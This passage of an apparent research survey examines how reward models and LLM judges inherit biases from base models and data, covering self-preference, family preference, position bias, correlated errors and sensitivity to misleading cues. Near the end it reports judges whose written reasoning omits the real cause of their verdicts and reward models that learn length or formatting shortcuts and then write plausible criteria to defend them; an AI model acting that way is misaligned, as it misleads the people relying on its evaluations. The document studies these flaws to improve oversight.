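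The findings are associations and don't prove what the reward models use internally. Each estimate for an unseen pair is also noisy because it comes from only five reward models. Even so, a relatively small set of features, including the writer of the answer and the gap between the user's ratings, explained about half the variation in how well the reward models did on unseen PRISM pairs.

### When the data and the base model combine

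Some flaws appear only with a particular combination of base model and preference data. We can see how by replacing clarity and warmth with length and accuracy in the earlier example. One frozen base model represents length at scale 2 and accuracy at scale 1, and the other does the reverse.

In one dataset, the preferred answer is always longer and more accurate. A second dataset contains the same pairs plus an equal number in which people preferred a short, accurate answer to a long, inaccurate one. Training stops when the reward model scores the preferred answer in every training pair 5 points above the other. The table gives each trained reward model's predicted probability that a person prefers the short, accurate answer to the long, inaccurate one.

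| Base model | Longer answers always more accurate | With added pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Represents length more strongly | 5% | 99% |
| Represents accuracy more strongly | 95% | 99% |

The reward model makes the error in only one of the four cases, when the base model that represents length more strongly is trained on the original data. A researcher who compared the two base models on the original data would conclude that the flaw was inherited. One who compared the two datasets using that same base model would conclude that the reward model learned it from the data. Both would be right, and because the error requires both the base model and the data, the flaw can't be divided into a percentage from each.

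The added pairs fix the ranking with either base model, but the base model that represents accuracy weakly needs twice as large a weight on accuracy to reach the same 5-point gap. With limited training, the weight might not grow that large. This could be one reason why the same preference data correct a flaw in some reward models but not in others.

Jargon may be a real case of this kind. Labellers chose the answer with jargon only slightly more often than the one without, yet the reward models favoured it much more than people did. A base model that represents jargon strongly could turn a weak pattern in the data into a strong preference. But jargon may also appear with other qualities that labellers liked, in which case the data alone could explain the result.

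Language models can also affect a reward model's shortcuts through the labels. Verhoeven and colleagues used human choices, and they suggest repeating the work with labels from language models, whose biases might strengthen or weaken the reward model's reliance on shortcuts. Researchers would need to vary the labelling model separately from the base model, because if the same language model did both jobs, they could not tell whether a bias had reached the reward model through its starting weights or its labels.

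## Do language models prompted as judges have the same problem?

A prompted judge gets no preference training for its task, so any tendency in its verdicts comes from the language model itself. It is still unclear whether that tendency comes from pretraining or from the developer's later tuning.

Research on judges has mostly looked at whose answers they favour, and much less at values such as agency and communion. A judge shows self-preference when it favours its own answers more than their quality explains, and family preference when it does the same for answers from other models in its family. Judges have other faults that are easy to confuse with these two. They overlook errors they would make themselves, they grade answers to questions they can't answer, and many tend to pick whichever answer comes first.

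### Four model families judging one another

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested judges from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 families. Each family supplied one answer to each of 194 prompts, and a judge from each family compared all six pairs of answers per prompt in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. No judge graded its own answers, so when a Qwen judge compared a Qwen answer with a Yi answer, a different Qwen model had written the Qwen answer.

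An answer's score is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, averaged over the two orders. A judge's support for a family is the family's average score over all prompts and opponents.

The gap between a judge's support for its own family's answers and its support for other families' answers reflects the quality of the answers as well as any bias. The Qwen judge gave Qwen answers a support of 0.620 and the other three families an average of 0.460, a gap of 0.160. The Yi judge gave Yi answers 0.497 and the others 0.501, a gap of −0.004. These gaps suggest that the Qwen judge is badly biased and the Yi judge is fair, but Qwen's answers did best with the panel as a whole and Yi's did worst, so a fair judge would also have given Qwen's answers more support.

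Awuni and colleagues therefore compared different judges on the same candidate (the family whose answers are under comparison). The three judges other than Qwen gave Qwen's answers 0.544 on average, 0.076 less than the Qwen judge did. The three judges other than Yi gave Yi's answers 0.421 on average, also 0.076 less than the Yi judge did.

| Family | Support from its own judge | Its judge's average support for the others | Other judges' average support for it | Gap within one judge | Gap on the same candidate |
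|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.460 | 0.544 | 0.160 | 0.076 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.486 | 0.509 | 0.056 | 0.034 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.486 | 0.459 | 0.057 | 0.084 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.501 | 0.421 | −0.004 | 0.076 |

(Rounding causes the small mismatch in the row for Llama.)

Some algebra shows why the two gaps differ. Write the support that judge j gives candidate c as

P(j, c) = 0.5 + b(c) + γ(j, c),

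where b(c) is the general strength of the candidate's answers and γ(j, c) is the extra support from this particular judge. Both are measured as departures from the average, so b adds up to zero over the four candidates, and γ adds up to zero over the candidates for each judge and over the judges for each candidate. For a family f, the gap within one judge then works out as 4/3 · [b(f) + γ(f, f)], while the gap on the same candidate is 4/3 · γ(f, f). Only the first contains the strength of the answers. Strength adds 0.084 to Qwen's apparent bias and takes 0.080 away from Yi's.

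Averaged over the four families, the gap on the same candidate is 6.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.4). Awuni and colleagues point out that this is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbours in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard that uses an LLM judge, though the two kinds of gap measure different things.

A judge's support for its own family accounts for only part of the 6.7 points. Each comparison has one point to share out, so when the Yi judge favours Yi over Qwen, it also lowers the support that Qwen gets from outside judges. If a judge's only leaning is a fixed bonus for its own family, the table implies bonuses of about 6 to 7 points for the Qwen, Gemma and Yi judges but little more than 1 point for the Llama judge, which may therefore have almost no family preference.

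### Could quality still explain the gap?

All the judges saw the same answers, so a general difference in quality cannot produce the gap. Awuni and colleagues still wanted a measure of quality that didn't come from language models. Three researchers compared 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them. One researcher failed quality criteria set in advance, and the other two agreed on 266 pairs.

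A regression on the pairs that could be matched with verdicts from all four judges estimated how much an answer's log-odds of winning rose when it came from the judge's own model family. The coefficient was 0.370 without the human verdicts and 0.382 with them. If the judges favored their own families' answers only because those answers were better, adding the human verdicts should have lowered the coefficient. But the two people disagreed on a third of the pairs, so they could have missed small differences in quality.

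Differences in quality between families can also look like self-preference if the judge is unskilled. A judge that picked winners at random would give every family 0.5, which is more than a weak family deserves. The Yi judge gave its own family 0.497, so random picking alone would reproduce Yi's gap almost exactly. Controlling for quality in the same way for every judge doesn't remove this effect. But random picking can't explain Gemma's result. The other judges gave Gemma 0.459, and random picking would have raised that only to 0.5, while the Gemma judge gave it 0.543. For Qwen, random picking would have lowered the judge's support for its own family.

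The average gap was positive in all 72 variants of the analysis, but it ranged from 0.039 to 0.231. Without the Qwen judge, it fell from 0.067 to 0.037. The direction of the effect is therefore much more certain than its size, at least for open-ended questions in English. The study didn't cover code or mathematics, where a judge's verdict can be checked.

### Do judges favour text they find predictable?

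A language model gives high probability to text that resembles what it would write. Awuni and colleagues measured the average log-probability per token that each judge gave to the first 400 characters of each answer. It was −0.69 (a probability of about 50% for a typical token) for answers from the judge's own family and −1.38 (about 25%) for other answers.

The difference in log-probability between the two answers statistically explains much of the family preference. With other controls in place, the same-family coefficient was 0.299, which means 35% higher odds of winning. Adding the log-probability difference as a control reduced the coefficient by 61%, to 0.116, or 12% higher odds.

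The fall doesn't prove that predictability causes the preference. Coefficients in this kind of regression can shift when a new variable enters, even without a causal link. A clear, well-organized answer might also be both easier to predict and better. To establish whether predictability is the cause, researchers would have to vary how predictable answers are to a judge without changing their quality.

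*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025) links self-preference to predictability. It was first released in 2024, the same year Stureborg and colleagues reported that judges favour predictable text. Wataoka and colleagues measured predictability using perplexity, the exponential of the negative average log-probability. Lower perplexity means more predictable text, and the log-probabilities above correspond to perplexities of about 2 and 4.

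Wataoka and colleagues took pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two chatbots, and sorted the pairs by how much the two answers differed in perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to the judge. Five of the six judges for which they could calculate perplexity clearly favoured the more predictable answer, and four of them did so more strongly than people did. When the perplexities were similar, it made little difference to most of the judges whether they had written the answer themselves. Wataoka and colleagues conclude that self-preference is fundamentally a preference for familiar text.

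In the same study, a judge that the OpenAssistant project built from Pythia doesn't fit this explanation well. It favoured predictable text more than people did and found its own answers more predictable than others, yet it rated its own answers slightly too low. GPT-4, which had the strongest self-preference, isn't among the six judges tested for this, because OpenAI doesn't give access to the necessary probabilities.

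GPT-4's score may also exaggerate its bias. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer to another model's, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other answer. The difference, 0.52, is the measure of self-preference. But people preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these pairs, so human mistakes would make up a larger share of the remaining 12%, and the measure counts GPT-4's disagreement with those mistakes as bias.

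Suppose that GPT-4's answer is really better in 90 of 100 pairs, and that people pick the worse answer 10% of the time. They would prefer the other answer in 18 pairs, and be wrong in 9 of them. A perfect judge would agree with people in 9 of those 18 pairs and in 81 of the remaining 82, so its measured self-preference would be 0.49 even though it has no bias toward GPT-4.

### Self-preference differs from judge to judge

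Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human ratings in a different way. Nine models answered 596 prompts, three trained people rated every answer on qualities such as completeness and faithfulness to a source text, and the nine models rated the same answers. The researchers then broke each judge's score into several parts:

judge's score = judge's leniency + sensitivity × human score + bonus for own answers + bonus for own family.

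The full statistical model also has terms for the quality being assessed and for random error. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers a bonus. Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet gave themselves almost none, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down, especially on faithfulness. Claude and GPT judges also favoured other models in their families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. For Llama, this agrees with the small bonus implied by the four-family comparison.

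The bonuses are small, around 0.02 on a scale where most average scores lie between 0.9 and 1. But the scores of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differ by about that much, so a bonus could reverse their order.

The strongest models had a positive bonus and one of the weakest had a negative one, which is roughly what imprecise human ratings would produce. If the raters miss part of the difference in quality between answers, a judge that detects it will seem to overrate its own answers when they are good and underrate them when they are poor. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that noise in the ratings can inflate their estimates. They got similar results when they replaced the human score with the average score from judges outside the family, so noisy human ratings are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

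*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the share of wins that a judge gave its own answers with the share that three strong models gave the same answers. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct gave its own answers 52.3% of the wins against Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The three reference models gave them 54.5%, so Qwen if anything underrated its own answers. Qwen would look biased if its verdicts were compared only with those of the Llama model, which gave Qwen 50.0%.

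Small models did far worse on this measure. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct exceeded the reference share by 41.7 points, and the 14-billion-parameter version by only 2.1. Chen and colleagues conclude that larger models have less self-preference, but much of the difference could come from random picking. All these models competed against a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. If the smallest one deserved to win 8% of the time but chose winners by coin toss, it would pick itself 50% of the time and so overrate itself by 42 points.

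*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on medicine, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. All eight models answered 620 questions that practising doctors had asked. Each model then ranked the eight answers to each question without seeing which model had written each one. Like Awuni and colleagues, the researchers compared how different judges rated the same answer. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven judges did.

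Every judge favoured its own answers, by 2.94 positions for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.97 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.32 for Qwen3.8 27B. Qwen3.8 27B's figure could easily come from randomness in its judging, which would move its answers from their average rank of 6.99 towards the middle, at 4.5. Randomness would have barely moved GPT-5.6 Sol's answers, which had an average rank of 4.30.

The judges showed self-preference whether or not they were told which model had written each answer. When Ansari and colleagues repeated the rankings on 200 of the questions with the models' names shown, self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 positions. Hiding the names therefore doesn't prevent self-preference, and the judges must be responding to something in the text, perhaps its style or the kind of evidence it gives. Changing the grading instructions also made little difference. When the researchers removed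 the list of criteria and asked only for a ranking by overall quality, self-preference was 1.26 positions.

The study also found that judges ranked the two answers from their own family 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did. This average includes each judge's ranking of its own answer, so Ansari and colleagues don't treat it as a separate measure of family preference. Still, if judges had favoured only their own answers, including the sibling model's answers would have cut the effect to about 0.6 positions. If both figures are plain averages over the same rankings, judges ranked their sibling's answer about 1.2 positions higher, and their own about 1.4 higher, than judges from other families did.

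Physicians haven't finished reviewing the answers, so nobody can tell yet how often a judge that placed its own answer higher was wrong.

### Shared errors and missing knowledge

A judge may also accept a bad answer because it would have given the same one. If a language model answers that the sky is blue because it reflects the sea, it will probably mark that answer correct whoever wrote it. This can look like favouritism towards similar models, even if the judge doesn't prefer their style.

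To study this, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, needed a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are. Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are usually right, so the measure has to subtract the agreement one would expect anyway:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

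If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the questions. If the actual figure is 91%, κ is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Goel and colleagues' version, CAPA, also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gave to each option.

Thirty-nine models answered 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult test covering 14 subjects, once as multiple choice and once in their own words. The multiple-choice answers were used to measure how similar the models were to each other. Nine judges marked the free-form answers right or wrong without seeing the correct solution.

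The more similar a model was to the judge, the higher the judge scored it, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of the higher scores are deserved, since models that resemble a capable judge tend to be capable themselves. After controlling for the candidate's accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 across the nine judges but remained statistically significant for each. For example, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. But in the multiple-choice form, the smaller Qwen model had been right only 41% of the time, compared with 51% for the Llama model.

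The pattern held across families as well as within them, so replacing a judge with one from another developer doesn't guarantee an independent opinion. Goel and colleagues also found that the mistakes of leading models become more alike as the models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a simpler measure, how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. It also found more of this agreement between accurate models, as well as between models with the same developer or underlying architecture.

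Correlated errors make agreement between judges less convincing. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. That sounds low, but the standard formula for the number of independent opinions gives

10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5.

Ten judges therefore provided about as much information as three or four independent ones. In up to 28% of the comparisons between two systems, one system seemed significantly better only when the analysis ignored the judges' shared errors.

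Models can make the same errors without sharing training, because some questions have a wrong answer that is more tempting than the others, and capable models may independently choose it. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLM judges with specialized grading models from two companies and found that both kinds tended to make the same errors. Shared training could explain this, but so could ambiguous grading rules, an overly literal reading of them, or a reluctance to give top marks. The data could not distinguish between these explanations.

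A judge can also fail because it doesn't know the subject. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and the Polish model Bielik took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. They scored 70 to 74 points on the knowledge test, where the examiners expected more than 90%. Another language model then graded the models' work, and its marks differed substantially from the human examiners'. The experiment doesn't show that ignorance of the law caused the difference, since the grader could have known the law but applied different standards.

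Missing knowledge is the flaw that prompted judges most clearly share with scalar reward models. It needs a different remedy from a preference for familiar text. Including a correct solution in the prompt should help a judge that can't work out the answer, but it would do little to stop a judge from favoring whichever of two correct answers is in the style of its own model family.

### When the order of the answers decides

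Most of the judges described here were given two or more answers at once, and many favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. This is called position bias. When Awuni and colleagues swapped the order of the two answers, the judges picked a different winner in 55.4% of the pairs. The rate was 78.8% for Gemma, 53.4% for Yi, 47.3% for Llama and 42.1% for Qwen.

Rates above 50% can't come from simple indecision. Suppose a judge has a preferred answer in each pair and picks it with probability p, independently each time. It names different winners in the two orders with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than one half. If the judge instead ignores the content and picks the first answer with probability q, the chance of a reversal is

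q² + (1 − q)²,

and this exceeds one half unless q is exactly 0.5. Gemma's reversal rate corresponds to picking the first answer about 88% of the time. The rates for Llama and Qwen are compatible with either explanation. Commercial models from the same period have the problem too. Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, Qwen-Plus and GLM-4-Plus changed their verdicts in more than 45% of cases when the answers changed places.

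Position bias is a trait of the language model and clearly differs between families, but it isn't evidence of family preference. A judge that always picks the first answer will favor its own family when that family's answer comes first and vote against it when it comes second. Position bias can still be mistaken for family preference. Gemma's verdicts alone differed from those of the balanced panel in 58.3% of comparisons, which could look like extreme family bias to someone who didn't know about the reversals.

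Judging every pair in both orders cancels position bias, but a pair whose verdict reverses counts as a tie, so any family preference in it is lost from the results. Among pairs with the same verdict in both orders, the average gap was 21.1 points instead of 6.7. Awuni and colleagues warn against treating this as the true size of family preference, because these pairs are a selected group in which the Qwen judge has much more weight than the Gemma judge.

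### Pretraining or later tuning?

Chen and colleagues come closest to showing where self-preference begins, because they also used pretrained models as judges, with two worked examples in the prompt. The pretrained Llama 3.1 8B overrated its own answers by 25.6 points, and the instruction-tuned version by only 0.2. They infer that self-preference exists after pretraining and that later tuning doesn't necessarily make it worse.

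The comparison is hard to interpret because pretrained models follow instructions poorly. The small Llama model may have been close to guessing, which would rate bad answers higher than they deserve. When the pretrained 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions judged each other, the smaller one overrated itself by 21.6 points and the larger one by 0.4.

Style evidently plays a part. In another test with the same two models, Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite all the answers in one style, which reduced the smaller model's excess from 18.7 points to 7.2. A judge that guessed would not react to style, but the rewriting may also have made the answers more similar in quality, which would reduce a guessing judge's excess too.

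To test the contribution of later tuning, they also trained the pretrained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on the same 200,000 conversations and had the resulting models judge each other's answers. Self-preference was 2.1 points for Llama and 1.1 for Qwen, compared with 6.1 and 7.6 for the versions that Meta and Alibaba had each tuned with their own data and methods. Different tuning data therefore seem to account for a good part of the self-preference in the released models, though the developers' methods also differed in other ways.

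Chen and colleagues suggest that the remainder may come from pretraining. But with 500 prompts, chance can move a share of wins by about 2 points, so the remainder may not be real. The experiment also tested only two base models, and it measured how each treated its own answers rather than a sibling model's.

Family-level results can't show whether a judge's bias comes from its base model. Two Qwen models of different sizes usually share much of their pretraining text, but they also tend to share instruction data, preference data and their developer's conventions for how answers should look. A judge that favours another model from its family may be responding to any of these. Explaining the bias as a preference for answers the judge finds more likely doesn't separate these causes either, because both pretraining and instruction tuning can make an answer more likely.

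Researchers could learn more from the likelihoods by calculating them with both the pretrained and released versions of each judge. If the pretrained version's likelihoods predicted the released judge's verdicts just as well, that would suggest that the judge's preferences come from pretraining. A stronger test would be to swap the instruction data between two model families, as Itzhak and colleagues did for cognitive biases, and check whether a judge then favours answers from models that share its pretraining or from models that share its tuning.

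## Does training a judge, or having it reason first, reduce the inheritance?

Training a language model to judge, or having it write out its reasoning before the verdict, usually makes it more accurate and can make it harder to mislead with superficial cues. It is still unclear whether either method reduces what the judge inherits from its base model, because studies of accuracy and robustness rarely compare model families trained on the same data.

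### From a written verdict to a score

A generative reward model keeps its base model's output layer, so developers can train it like any other language model. The prompt contains the task, the question and two answers, and the correct continuation is the letter of the answer that people preferred. If the labeller chose the first answer, the loss that Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, use is

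loss = −log π(A | s),

where s is the whole prompt and π(A | s) is the probability that the next token is "A".

This model compares two answers, but reinforcement learning needs a score for each one. Wang and colleagues therefore generate a reference answer and compare the new answer y with it in both orders, to offset position bias:

r(x, y) = ½ · [π(A | y comes first) + π(B | y comes second)].

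Suppose an answer that explains the blue sky by scattered light has a 90% chance of winning when it comes first and a 70% chance when it comes second. Its score is the average, 0.8.

Reading off a probability works less well when the model reasons in writing. By the time it reaches the verdict, its own reasoning has usually settled the matter, so the probability of "A" is close to 0 or 1. Take a user who asks whether to accept a job abroad, and two sensible answers, one for going and one for staying near family. Suppose that in 70% of runs the model writes mostly about the user's career and then favours going with probability 0.95. In the other 30% it writes mostly about the family and favours going with probability 0.10. Overall it favours going in

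0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 69.5%

of runs, but any single run returns 0.95 or 0.10. To estimate the overall figure, a developer has to sample many runs and count the verdicts.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, turn a reward model's sampled verdicts into rewards. The reward model compares several answers from the policy with one another, or with a few answers from a fixed reference model, and each policy answer's reward is proportional to the number of comparisons it wins. The reward model can also decide each comparison by majority vote over eight sampled verdicts.

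Majority voting reduces random variation but amplifies a consistent leaning. A reward model that favours going abroad in about 70% of single runs would favour it in about 90% of majority votes over nine runs.

### What comes with the output layer

The output layer holds a list of weights for each token, and the token's raw value is the weighted sum of the hidden state. Write u_A and u_B for the weights of the two letters. If the model can only answer "A" or "B", then

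P(first answer is better) = σ((u_A − u_B) · h(s)).

This has the same form as a scalar head with w = u_A − u_B, except that the hidden state h(s) is computed from both answers. *GRAM* also shows that its full training loss is the Bradley-Terry loss plus a small term that discourages overconfidence. With its settings, the loss for a pair is lowest when the model gives the labelled choice a probability of 90%.

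A scalar reward model's head usually starts with random weights, while a generative reward model starts as a prompted judge, with any family preference that judge has. If the base were frozen, the directions that the training data don't cover would therefore hold random noise in a scalar reward model but the base model's judgement in a generative one. This suggests that generative reward models may inherit more, but we can't infer how much more because real training changes the whole network.

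A generative reward model also inherits useful knowledge from its base model. In their survey of reward models for reasoning, Liu and colleagues report that the judging ability of generative reward models is closely related to the reasoning ability of their base models, especially in mathematics and code. They also find that generative models typically outperform scalar ones built from the same base on some reasoning tasks. Part of this advantage may therefore come from useful abilities inherited from the base model.

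An implicit reward model keeps the output layer but doesn't get this advantage. Its score is the log-ratio between the probabilities that the trained model and, usually, its base model give an answer. Christian and colleagues used the same measure to compare Llama with Gemma. Before training, the trained model and its base are identical, so the base model's initial preferences among answers cancel out and every score is zero.

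Razin and colleagues trained scalar and implicit reward models from six Gemma, Qwen and Llama models on the same preference data. The scalar models were usually more accurate when GPT-4.1 had paraphrased or translated the test answers, while the implicit ones did as well or better on mathematics and code. They also tested generative reward models that say "Yes" or "No" when asked if an answer is good, and found that their main conclusions about scalar models held for these too.

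A generative reward model's "Yes" or "No" comes from a hidden state computed from the whole answer, as a scalar reward model's score does. An implicit reward instead depends on the probabilities of the words in the answer. Like a scalar model, a generative reward model can therefore inherit the base model's representation of which answers are similar. It can also inherit the base model's initial verdicts.

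### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data

*GRAM* compares the two designs directly. Wang and colleagues trained both from the same Llama Instruct models on 400,000 pairs from Unified Feedback. They tested them on 1,000 new pairs from that collection, on RewardBench, and on a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Base model | Design | New pairs, same collection | RewardBench | Helpful, honest, harmless |
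|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Scalar | 68.3 | 72.8 | 76.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Generative | 65.3 | 78.8 | 77.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Scalar | 69.3 | 74.1 | 76.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Generative | 66.8 | 80.0 | 80.3 |

With only 1,000 test pairs, a gap of about 3 points on familiar data could be due to chance, but it appears at both sizes. The generative models' advantage on RewardBench is about twice as large.

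The pattern is consistent with the scalar models moving further from their base models to fit the dataset. Wang and colleagues suggest instead that a prompt with two answers and an instruction is a noisier training example and therefore harder to overfit. When they froze some of the base model's parameters, the generative model's RewardBench score rose from 80.0 to 82.6 with the 8B base but fell from 78.8 to 76.8 with the 3B base, so keeping more of the base model doesn't always help.

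The full method first trains the model to write two answers to each prompt, without using the preference labels. This step and the term against overconfidence together raised the 8B generative model to 70.4 on familiar data and 85.1 on RewardBench, so a generative design does not have to reduce accuracy on familiar data.

*RRC* tests whether a model that ranks answers better also gives a better reward. Wang and colleagues trained scalar and generative reward models from the same Llama models on 40,500 labelled pairs from HelpSteer3. The generative models also learned from the annotators' written reasons, so they had some information that the scalar models did not. With the 3B base, the generative model was clearly better at picking the preferred answer on RM-Bench and JudgeBench.

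The researchers then used the reward models to train a policy from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table gives the policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, in percent. The win rate was 27.4 before reinforcement learning.

| Reward | 3B reward model | 8B reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar score | 30.5 | 33.2 |
| Generative, probability of the letter | 31.4 | 35.8 |
| Generative, number of wins | 36.4 | 38.7 |
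| Generative, number of wins with eight votes | 37.8 | 40.0 |

When the generative verdict was used as a probability, it gained only 0.9 or 2.6 points over the scalar score. On WildBench, another chat benchmark, the 8B generative model did slightly worse than the scalar one, 48.3 against 49.8. Counting wins helped much more, which suggests that converting the verdict into a score had lost much of the improvement in ranking.

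These gains are weak evidence about inheritance, because a policy can raise its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by matching the preferences of the LLM judge that picks the winners. All the reward models in these two comparisons were also based on Llama, so the comparisons can't measure a gap between model families.

### Resistance to misleading cues

A judge that is accurate on ordinary pairs of answers can still switch its choice for a bad reason. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces JudgeBiasBench to measure this. The benchmark takes pairs of answers labelled with a human preference and adds a cue that favours the worse answer or counts against the better one. For example, a judge may correctly pick the answer that says 0.9 is larger than 0.11, but switch to the wrong answer when that answer cites an invented textbook.

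The benchmark has twelve kinds of cue. Seven change a feature of the answers: length, citations, attractive formatting, a confident tone, agreement with the user, a cheerful tone or specific details. Two change the text around the answers. One adds a claim that 90% of people prefer the worse answer, and the other adds a remark that makes the second answer look like a correction of the first. Another cue puts the worse answer first. In the remaining two, the better answer opens by stating its author's gender or race.

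The measure is

bias sensitivity = verdicts that were right before the cue and wrong after it / verdicts that were right before the cue.

If a judge gets 800 pairs right, then gets 160 of those wrong when the cue is added, its sensitivity is 20%. Counting only pairs that the judge first got right helps separate bias from ignorance, but it doesn't remove the effect of randomness. A judge that tossed a coin for every verdict would have a sensitivity of 50%.

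Some changes in verdicts could be random, even for good reward models. The Skywork-Reward-V2 model built from Llama 3.1 8B had a sensitivity of 11.4%, with 288 verdicts going from right to wrong and 243 from wrong to right. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.056).

The published averages cover twelve cues for generative judges but nine for scalar reward models, because the cues about position and surrounding text don't apply to scalar models. The table averages the nine shared cues for all models, weighting each cue by its number of test pairs.

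| Base model | Evaluator | Preference training | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Prompted judge | None | 20.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | Scalar, Skywork-Reward-V2 | 26 million pairs | 11.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Scalar, Skywork-Reward-V2 | The same 26 million pairs | 11.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Scalar, earlier Skywork model | Skywork's earlier, smaller dataset | 20.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Generative, Selene | Its developer's own data | 27.6% |

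Within the Llama rows, the two Skywork models have the same design but differ by 9 points, so preference data can matter a great deal. The two Skywork-Reward-V2 models have the same average despite using different base models with the same data. Large-scale preference training may have removed any family difference in overall susceptibility to these cues. However, this is only one pair of models, and resisting a fake citation is different from weighing freedom against love.

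Training reduced some kinds of sensitivity much more than others. Qwen3 8B's sensitivity to length was 41.2% as a prompted judge and 12.5% in the scalar reward model built from it. Sensitivity to attractive formatting barely changed, from 22.4% to 22.2%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that preferences acquired in pretraining are hard to remove, but they don't test this. Labellers often choose formatted answers too, so the preference data could have taught the same preference again.

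They also trained both designs from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on preference pairs from the same source. The scalar model had an average sensitivity of 33.3% over its nine cues, and the generative model had 20.7% over all twelve. The difference in cues can't explain why the generative model's sensitivity was lower. Even if the three extra cues had never affected its judgments, its average over the shared nine would be at most about 31%.

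However, the generative model was less accurate than the scalar model on the unaltered pairs, at 73.1% against 77.0%. Its advantage in robustness may also come partly from its training, which began with reasoning written by GPT-4o and continued with reinforcement learning, while the scalar model learned only from the pairs. So although the two models share a base model, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of keeping the output layer.

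### What written reasoning changes

Some newer models can answer with or without written reasoning, so researchers can test the effect of reasoning without changing the weights. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) did this with small Qwen3 models in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*. They measured how consistent the 4-billion-parameter model's verdicts were when they added a potentially misleading cue.

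| Change to the prompt | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the answers | 83.4% | 91.3% |
| Claim that 90% of people prefer one answer | 86.6% | 91.8% |
| Lengthen the worse answer | 73.9% | 83.5% |
| Name a demographic group as the author's | 87.8% | 93.2% |
| Name Qwen3, ChatGPT or a human expert as the author | 91.2% | 93.2% |

The gain was smallest for the cue closest to family preference. On difficult chat questions, reasoning lowered consistency for that cue from 85.7% to 83.7%. These figures combine all three names and come from a single Qwen judge, so we can't tell from them whether the judge favours Qwen. Judges also prefer their own answers when they aren't told who wrote them, and a test that relies on names would miss this.

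Reasoning raised this model's accuracy by 10.5 points on RewardBench and by 8.9 points on a multilingual version of the test. The gain in other languages was large, but there is no sign that their disadvantage relative to English shrank. Reasoning also helps little when the underlying model is weak. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, got 44.5% of the difficult chat comparisons right without reasoning and 46.6% with it, still worse than guessing.

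Zhou and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on either correct verdicts alone or verdicts with reasoning from a stronger model. They then applied the same reinforcement learning to each version, with misleading cues in the training data. Sensitivity was 14.3% after training on verdicts alone, compared with 14.1% with reasoning from Gemini 2.0 Flash, 12.1% with reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 and 10.8% with reasoning from GPT-4o. The source of the reasoning evidently matters, and a judge trained to copy another model's reasoning may pick up that model's biases as well as its skill.

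A judge's written reasoning may also omit the real cause of its verdict. *The Silent Judge* (2025) gave two LLM judges cues about who wrote an answer and when, and found that labelling an answer as new made both more likely to choose it. The judges' explanations rarely mentioned the label and usually justified the choice by the answer's content.

In *RIGHTDIFF*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe "rationale drift", in which a generative reward model that is rewarded only for reaching the labelled verdict can learn to rely on length or formatting and then write plausible criteria to defend its choice. When preparing training examples, they therefore hide the answers from the model that writes the criteria. They instead give it the question and a list of differences between the answers, with stylistic differences marked as immaterial.

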